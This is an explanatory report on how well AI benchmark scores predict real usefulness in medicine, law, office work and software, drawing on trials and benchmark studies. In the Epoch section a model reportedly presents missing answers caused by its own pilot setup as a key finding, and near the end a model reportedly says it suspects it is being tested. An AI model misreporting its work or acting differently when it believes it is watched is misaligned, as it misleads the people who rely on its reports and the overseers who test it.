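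*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested a similar prediction for benchmarks closer to paid work. It used 96 model configurations from a public July 2026 leaderboard, all with scores on the same twelve benchmarks. Four of these were "economic" benchmarks, which imitate professional tasks or work with software tools. The average score on the other eleven benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in a held-out economic benchmark. Those eleven included the other three economic benchmarks, which makes this easier than predicting from academic tests alone.

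A user still can't tell from an average which tasks the model will fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by rating each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and different kinds of knowledge, and estimating each model's ability on the same scales. If a question requires level 4 in logical reasoning and a model has level 2, the model will probably fail, however good it is at everything else. In tests with 15 models, predictions of success on individual questions were more accurate with these ratings than without them, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

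### What do the correlations leave open?

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary go together among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor behind the models' scores. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test, which pushes up the correlations between tests. A hospital choosing between two models from the same month can expect less agreement between tests.

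It is also unclear why the scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that models may have one deep ability that improves performance on everything, or many separate abilities that developers improve one by one because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both cases, but only a deep ability would help much with tasks that nobody trained the model for, such as using one insurer's unusual claims system. As weak evidence for separate abilities, Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at agentic tasks but not at advanced mathematics. That fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents.

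Two tests may also rank models similarly because they are built alike. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of "knowledge" and tests of "reasoning" correlated with each other about as strongly as with tests of their own kind, so the study could not separate the two. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared answer format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively. Ordinary work has no answer format, so any agreement that comes from format will not carry over to deployment.

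Even a perfect correlation would show only how the models rank. A model that beats another on every exam may well beat it in a hospital too, but both may still make too many mistakes to be useful there. Zhu accepts that his results leave open how models perform on realistic professional tasks with tools and interaction. A hospital could sensibly use a combined index to decide which models to try, but not to work out how often the chosen model will miss a dangerous drug combination when a nurse has entered only part of the patient's history.

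## Do models that pass medical exams help patients and doctors?

Medical researchers have tested language models on old hospital records, in conversation with the public and in working clinics, so hospitals have better evidence for choosing a model than most employers do. The results are mixed. In a British trial, people who asked a model about an illness were worse at identifying it than those who looked it up themselves. In Kenya, a model that checked clinicians' notes improved the diagnoses and treatment plans they recorded, but a randomised trial did not find that their patients recovered better.

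### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each of them one or two medical scenarios to act out. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

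The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group used the language model GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. An answer counted as correct if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 answers.

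When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but were significantly worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If the model users named one a third of the time, the control group did so a little under half the time.

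The fall from 95% to 34% is the trial's best-known result, but it may exaggerate the gap. Wrong guesses were not penalized, which favored long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Scores for choosing a course of action don't have this problem, and that choice matters more to a patient. The gap on that measure was only about 12 points, and much of the error came from the models, which chose wrongly in 44% of cases even when they had all the facts.

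### Where the information was lost

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with about 95% when the models received the whole scenario. About half of the users whose conversations included a relevant condition then left it out of their final answer.

The first loss was partly due to what users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described the student's headache to GPT-4o in very similar words, but only one said that it had started suddenly, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain and something a doctor would have asked about. GPT-4o told that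 user to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss occurred because users couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

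### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human users would have revealed the problem. They first gave the models 236 questions from the MedQA exam dataset that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model answered over 80% of the exam questions on a condition correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were correct. The comparison is rough because some conditions had very few questions (tinnitus had six), so it could have missed a moderate relationship.

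The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told to play a patient without medical knowledge and to use everyday language. These simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the right action in 57.3%. They also failed on different scenarios than people did. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing the right action, people scored only two to three points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores.

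One likely reason is that simulated patients behave too much alike. In ten attempts at the same scenario with the same model, they almost always chose the right action either all ten times or not at all. Real participants varied far more. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one held back symptoms to test the model's suggestions. A language model playing a patient has just read a tidy description of the case, so it will probably pass on the important details, even if it uses simple words.

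### Checking a benchmark's assumptions

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, propose that every medical benchmark come with a list of what it takes for granted, so that a hospital can check which assumptions hold in its own setting. For the Oxford scenarios, when a model answers them alone, the list looks roughly like this:

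- Doctors write the questions. In use, patients write them.
- Each question contains all the necessary information. Patients may omit or misreport some of it.
- The model answers a single question. In use, there is a conversation.
- The model's answer is the final decision. In use, the patient decides.
- Accuracy is the outcome that matters. In use, the outcome depends on what the patient does with the answer.

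Raman and colleagues judge that the second assumption holds partially and the others not at all. They then dropped the assumptions one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the gap. When patients' own wording replaced the doctors' text, the models' accuracy at naming conditions fell from 95% to 83%. Moving from a single question to a conversation reduced it to 64%. Accuracy fell another 30 points, to 34%, between the model's suggestions and the user's answer.

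By this estimate, better benchmarks could reveal about half of the gap, because testers can collect real questions and conversations and score the model on them. The other half depends on what people do with the advice, which testers can only learn by observing them. The estimate comes from one study, and the sizes of the first two steps depend on their order. Raman and colleagues also treat the Oxford trial as an example of deployment, although its participants were healthy volunteers following a script. Real patients can feel their own symptoms, but may also be frightened and in a hurry.

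Raman and colleagues say that a small sample of real questions is enough to test the assumptions about wording and conversation. This only partly answers the objection that such checks cost too much, because they also say that testing the assumptions about people's decisions may require a randomised trial.

### When the model has to order the tests

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can decide which tests to order, a skill that exams leave out. It used the records of 2,400 real emergency patients with abdominal pain, all of whom had appendicitis, pancreatitis, or an inflammation of the gallbladder or colon. In one version, the model received all the information at once. In the other, it received only the patient's history and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans until it was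 ready to diagnose.

The data licence ruled out commercial models such as GPT-4, so Hager and colleagues used Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and others derived from it. With full information, the models were 16 to 25 percentage points less accurate than four hospital doctors, who got about 87% to 93% of a sample of 80 cases right. The models' accuracy fell another 11 to 13 points when they had to request the information themselves. They often skipped the physical examination or a necessary blood test. They also had trouble telling whether a laboratory result was above or below the normal range, even with the range printed next to it.

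Much of this is now out of date. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) repeats the comparison with recent models on records from the same hospital database. It covers 19 classes of diagnosis instead of four conditions. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses in both studies.

| Model | Study | Full information | Model requests information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Hager and colleagues | 58.8 | 45.5 |
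| WizardLM | Hager and colleagues | 65.1 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | *MIMIC-Note-Extract* | 82.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | *MIMIC-Note-Extract* | 86.7 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | *MIMIC-Note-Extract* | 88.7 | 87.9 |

For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gap between seeing the whole case and having to ask for information has practically disappeared. Qwen 3.5 2B, a very small model, is only 7 points behind Gemini when it sees the whole case, but 37 points behind when it has to ask. A buyer who compared the two only on complete cases would badly underestimate how much worse Qwen does when it has to ask.

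Other recent results are similarly high. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a diagnostic system built on Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 92.8% of 437 hospital admissions and 87.3% of another 109. Hager's doctors were about as accurate, although they read different cases. GPT-4o averaged 95.6% on abdominal cases in *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), but this test was easier than diagnosing patients in an emergency department because the prompt listed the four possible diagnoses.

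Tests on hospital records also leave out the step that went wrong in Oxford, because a doctor has already questioned the patient and written up the history. Taking the history is a large part of making a diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases.

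### Doctors with a model

In early studies, doctors gained little from AI assistance, even though they know better than laypeople which symptoms matter and can better judge a model's suggestions. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed written cases only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and again the AI did better alone. The doctors evidently did not take advice that would have improved their answers.

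A result can also look good only because of what the researchers measured. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Abaluck and others in which health workers tested patients for conditions such as malaria. With a model's help, the workers reconsidered their diagnoses and the tests they had ordered, and they rated the resulting notes more highly. But they got no better at testing the patients who needed it.

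### The Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the clinical officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem and a yellow one for moderate concerns. A red alert signals a safety risk, and the clinician has to read it before continuing.

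*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed visit records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers came from Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, so some had an interest in the result.

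A mostly different group of researchers, including some from Penda, then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of the officers' patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

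After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment can reverse the direction of the result because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, for example, the analysis included 90 patients from the AI group and 585 from the control group. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is true in absolute terms, since only about one patient in 50 had a treatment failure, but the results are consistent with the tool preventing a large share of those failures or none of them.

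The written records did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the recorded diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But a tool that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care. The trial found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use or in the treatment of high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

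Clinicians also ignored much good advice. The experts examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts judged 72% of these decisions unjustified.

AI Consult can still prevent a serious error in an individual case. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby, and she says she would have sent the child home without the tool. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The trials show that the tool dependably improves records, but whether it dependably improves health is still unknown. The researchers' simulations suggest that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

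### A model that asks the questions

The Oxford participants had to decide what to tell the model. Google's AMIE, a system for medical conversations, instead keeps a list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, and asks the patient questions to get those facts. Before giving its assessment, it summarises the information it has gathered so that the patient can correct it.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 real patients of a Boston clinic. The patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, and their clinicians received the transcript and a summary. Eight weeks later, researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's records. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included it in 90% of cases and ranked it in the top three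 in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know which were AMIE's rated its diagnoses and the clinicians' as similar in quality, but found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

This is much better than the Oxford result, but the studies differ in almost every respect. The Boston patients reported their own symptoms, and the study excluded emergencies, mental health problems and anyone who could not use a computer. The clinicians saw AMIE's list before they made their diagnoses, so the 90% may be too high. A doctor watched every conversation and corrected errors afterwards. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether AMIE left patients better off.

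### Would newer models or trained users close the gap?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have surpassed. The Oxford trial used models from 2024, and both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, which Penda chose partly because it answered quickly. The trials may therefore underrate current models. The results on hospital records support this view, since the best recent models lose little accuracy when they have to request information.

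The evidence that models help is weaker for advice on how urgently to seek care. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2025 study, tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 short cases and found no overall improvement with newer models. The best model got 78% right. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the tool recognised classic emergencies such as strokes but underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies overall. It advised seeing a doctor within a day or two in some cases of failing breathing or a dangerous complication of diabetes. Doctors wrote these cases, so the errors were not caused by users describing their symptoms poorly.

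According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect typical use, because users are expected to ask follow-up questions and add context. That could well improve the product's advice, but Raman estimates that conversation made things worse in the Oxford trial, and only a trial with users can show whether it now helps. More context isn't always better, either. When a relative or friend in the case played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

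Training and support for users seem to help. At Penda, the tool's effect grew after managers began encouraging clinicians to use it. Over the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, so they may have learned to avoid the errors that triggered them. But these were professionals who used the tool every day, and none of these studies taught members of the public how to describe their symptoms to a model, so it is unclear how much such training would help them.

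### What decides whether a good score carries over

How well an exam score predicts a model's usefulness probably depends most on the information the model is given. The score should predict best when a professional has already examined the patient and recorded the findings, because the task then resembles an exam question. When a layperson has to supply the facts, the model also needs to ask for them well, which the exam didn't test.

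The interface determines whether anybody sees the advice in time. Clinicians had to press a button to get feedback from Penda's first version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs automatically. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it. The tool now runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes. Penda also made the alerts less sensitive, because clinicians may start to ignore a tool that interrupts too often.

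Finally, someone has to be able to check the advice and be willing to act on it. The Oxford participants were willing but could hardly tell which suggestions were right, while the Kenyan clinicians had the training to judge but often disregarded sound advice. A more accurate model would help the Oxford participants, since fewer of the suggestions they choose from would be wrong, but it would do less for a clinician who dismisses the alert.

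## Do models with high scores do legal, office and software work reliably?

Good test scores carry over to some legal, office and software tasks more easily than to medicine. One might expect this, because lawyers, office workers and programmers mostly produce documents and code that a colleague can check before they do any harm, while clinicians often have less time for checking. But checking documents and code takes time too, and a model that is usually right can still make mistakes that a busy reader misses.

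### Legal work

GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but that didn't show whether a model would help anyone do legal work. Schwarcz and colleagues tested this in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomised trial in which upper-level law students did six legal tasks. They worked with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, with Vincent AI, a tool that searches legal sources before it answers, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent. Students who used o1-preview handed in some invented material, while those who used Vincent handed in about as much as students without AI. The participants were students doing set exercises, so the trial can't show how practising lawyers would do with a client's messy file.

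The *Vals Legal AI Report* (2025) compared commercial legal tools with lawyers. The best tools did better at answering questions about documents and summarising them, while the lawyers did better at redlining (marking up changes to a contract) and at research in company filings.

Newer legal benchmarks are stricter. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes one whose main measure gives no credit to work that gets an important fact wrong, for example by citing a source that doesn't exist. OpenAI claims that its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passes more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. This claim only compares the two models, so Astra's pass rate could still be low.

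Invented citations also reach real courts. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about them, which held several hundred cases by the end of 2025. People without a lawyer submitted some of these citations, but *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from April 2026 in which a leading law firm made the same mistake.

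Such a count shows that the problem is real and that checking sometimes fails, but it doesn't give an error rate. To calculate one, we would need to know how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. If a database held 1,000 cases, the rate would be 1% for 100,000 filings and 0.01% for 10 million. The database also misses fabrications that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer removed before filing. The count can rise because models get worse, more people use them, or judges start looking for fabrications.

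Measuring an error rate requires a fixed set of questions. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested leading legal research tools on such a set and found that they hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. That range includes answers that misdescribed a real source as well as those that invented something, and the tools date from 2024, so it isn't the current rate of invented citations.

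### Two tests of office work

OpenAI's GDPval tests whether models can produce the kinds of documents that office workers produce. According to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy, all involving much work on a computer, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote using a spreadsheet of prices and relevant international standards, which the model must look up. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. Expert graders compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call it a tie.

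When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of the comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham. OpenAI has since made a second version of GDPval with longer assignments. IBTimes UK reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on that version.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers, bought samples of their past work and kept 240 projects after review, including some from other sources. Each project has a brief, the files needed to do the job and the professional's finished work. On average, a project took the professional 29 hours (the median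 was 11.5) and cost $633. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent at launch passed six of 240 projects (2.5%). Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for newer models. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports three more results from the comparison that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

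| Agent | Automation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Hinchcliffe |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Hinchcliffe |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Hinchcliffe |

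With 240 projects, the last figure has a margin of sampling error of about six points either way. The figure also comes from a company presenting its own product. But even 35% would be 14 times the best score at launch, so the original paper's statement that most such work "remains far beyond" AI agents is out of date.

Human graders are important here because the center's automated judge passed far too much of the new models' work. The center had tuned the judge on older models, for which human graders had accepted 3.3% of the work. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this, and today's agents are still poor at using 3D software.

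Mazeika and colleagues report that their human graders agreed more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because when only 2.5% of projects pass, two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement will become a better test of the graders as more projects pass.

### Why the two tests disagree

In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work. The most obvious difference is that GDPval mostly requires text, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well, while the Remote Labor Index mostly requires things that people look at or listen to, such as animations. An agent that writes excellent reports may be unable to make these. The Remote Labor Index has this emphasis partly because Mazeika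 and colleagues excluded work that graders could not easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming.

Project length explains little of the gap between the two tests, though Brand and Burnham also cite it as a reason. The Center for AI Safety later found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. Length may still matter within one type of work.

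In the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The center now gives them up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics processor if they need one, and a second agent that criticises the work until it approves it or the budget runs out. Testers call this effort to get the best out of a model elicitation. Some of the progress in the table therefore comes from better tools, but probably not most of it, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first agents and scored only 4%.

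GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ less in their scoring rules than in their results, because both count a tie with the professional as a success. But a GDPval grader compares two pieces of work, so a mediocre report can win if the other one is worse. A Remote Labor Index grader must also decide whether a client would accept the work, and one serious flaw, such as a video that drifts out of sync with its voiceover, can be enough to reject it.

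In both tests, the agent receives a complete brief and delivers its work once. The requirements don't change halfway through, and the agent has no colleague to ask. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test closer to an ordinary job, in which Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that a human employee's work would have to meet, but every piece of work would still have needed revision or been rejected.

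One of the failures shows why 65% can be much less useful than it sounds. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A manager who read only the conclusion would have been misled, even if most of the report was fine.

The researchers had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This makes sense for finding out what models can't yet do, but a test that drops each task that models master will keep showing failure, however good the models become.

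### Software

Software work should be the easiest to test, because a program can check much of it automatically. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from open-source projects, and a model has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, which lowers scores. These two errors don't cancel out predictably. Since about 16% of the 500 problems have faulty tests, a model that scores well above 84% may have remembered what the faulty tests require as well as how to fix the bugs.

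Even correct tests of a component can miss how it performs in the full system. In *LLM4LLM*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent speed up one component of an image-recognition model. The new code was much faster when tested alone, but it made the whole program slower when used inside the full model. The agent had optimised for fetching data from slow memory, as the isolated test required, but in the full model the previous step had just left the data in fast memory. To avoid this, Zeng and colleagues built a system that accepts a change only after testing it inside the full model. The system sped up all ten language models they tried.

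For most programming, those conditions include the involvement of a programmer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. Each of 246 tasks was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%. The trial was small and its developers knew their code unusually well, so a beginner might have gained more. Its more lasting lesson is probably that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

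METR repeated the experiment with newer tools in late 2025. Developers from the first trial now seemed to work about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both results were compatible with no effect. The experiment had also become harder to run because many developers did not submit tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the trial understated its benefit.

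The most recent finding comes from a much more favourable setting, an AI company using its own best models. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, METR concluded in November 2026, with many uncertainties, that internal models were about doubling the speed of Anthropic's AI progress. The finding doesn't contradict the 2025 trial, which involved different models and people and measured a different outcome.

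Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Before a release, someone has to decide what to build, review the code and fit it into the existing product, so faster coding can leave more work waiting at those stages. Measuring the benefit of AI in lines of code would overestimate it several times over.

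### How small errors add up

A long job requires many steps, so a model can be good at each step and still usually fail. Suppose that a job has 20 steps, that a model gets each one right 95% of the time, and that any error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

To finish 95% of such jobs, the model would have to get about 99.7% of the steps right.

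Errors are independent when a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Errors are rarely completely independent. For example, a model that misunderstands the brief may get every step wrong. A model that averages 95% per step could therefore complete anywhere from 95% of jobs to none of them. It completes 95% if all its errors fall on the other 5% of jobs, and none if every job contains exactly one error.

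Checking the work can keep an error from ruining the job. If someone checks each step and corrects 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of getting all 20 steps right rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Checking only the final result takes less work but is less effective. Suppose the reviewer accepts all good results and a tenth of the bad ones. Of 100 jobs, the reviewer would accept 36 good results and about six bad ones, so roughly one in seven accepted results would be wrong. The reviewer can send the rest back for another attempt, but that helps only if the model doesn't repeat its mistake.

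METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In November 2025, METR first estimated this horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, was 27 minutes. An employer who needs that higher success rate therefore has to give the model much shorter tasks than the 50% horizon suggests.

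If the model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is less than a third of that, so the model fails at many short tasks for reasons other than their length. Newer models have much longer horizons, but longer horizons don't by themselves remove the gap between succeeding half the time and succeeding dependably. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and results from the Remote Labor Index suggest that time is a poor measure of difficulty for office work in general.

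### How large are the errors?

A misspelt heading and a deleted database count equally as failures in a success rate. Perrett and colleagues therefore measured the size of errors as well as their number. They gave GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for programming, the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition. Contestants had to write one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in each of 7,700 datasets they couldn't see. Nine teams of statisticians with doctorates had entered. The model wrote 20 programs.

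Three of the 20 programs didn't run. Eight used a ready-made statistical package and estimated the effects about as well as the middle of the human field, although their margins of error were less trustworthy. The other nine tried to implement a method from scratch and did worse. Five of these failed badly, including two that were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations, when an effect of 0.8 standard deviations would normally count as large. None of the 20 matched the best human entries.

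The paper gives too much weight to the largest errors. A statistician who ran the program on a single dataset would see at once that an effect of 100 billion standard deviations is absurd. The slightly overconfident results of the eight good programs are more dangerous in practice because they look reasonable. The comparison also favours the experts. A team could test its program on invented data and revise it before the deadline, while the study scored each of the model's programs without revision. The study shows that the model's first drafts are much less reliable than experts' finished work, but not that models can't do the job.

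Perrett and colleagues reply that better instructions would reflect the skill of the person who wrote them, and that consistency is part of expertise. The second point is stronger, since eight of the 20 programs (40%) were good. At that rate, someone who asked for three programs would get at least one good one about 78% of the time, but would need to know enough statistics to recognise it.

Newer models are still inconsistent, though perhaps less so. According to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test that requires models to find and calculate figures from real spreadsheets and reports. Its average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the remaining questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. Either way, a user who asks each such question five times can expect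 at least one wrong answer to more than a third of them. This supports the claim about variation, but the competition would have to be repeated to find out whether newer models also make such enormous errors.

### A passing lag or a lasting limit?

Some researchers and executives expect the gap between scores and useful work to close as tools improve and people learn to use them. The Remote Labor Index supports this view, as its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a similar pattern with simpler work. In over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks, AI improved broadly and continuously, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. If progress is that even, models will soon pass most of the tasks they fail today. Businesses may just need time to change their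 procedures, as Epoch did with its charts.

Others think the gap comes from what tests leave out and will persist as models improve. To score a task fairly, a tester has to fix the brief, supply the files and decide in advance what counts as finished. In a real office, working these things out is often the hard part. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with people, so even a score of 100% would leave that untested. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met Epoch's standard for employees, although they lead its index of general capability. Testing may also become less informative as models improve. Denar.mk reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 says more often than the company's other recent models that it suspects it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

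The lag seems the better explanation for self-contained work, where scores have risen too fast, and across too many kinds of project, for the failures of 2025 to be a fixed limit. It is less convincing for work that requires finding out what the client wants or taking responsibility for the result, because the scores that have risen don't measure either. Brand and Burnham expect high-scoring models to change jobs without replacing them, with workers spending more time delegating and checking.

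The figures for software can distinguish the two explanations. If the problem is mainly a lag, releases should start to catch up with coding activity as companies reorganise, even without better models. If they don't, writing code was never the main limit on releases, and higher scores on coding tests will do little to increase them.

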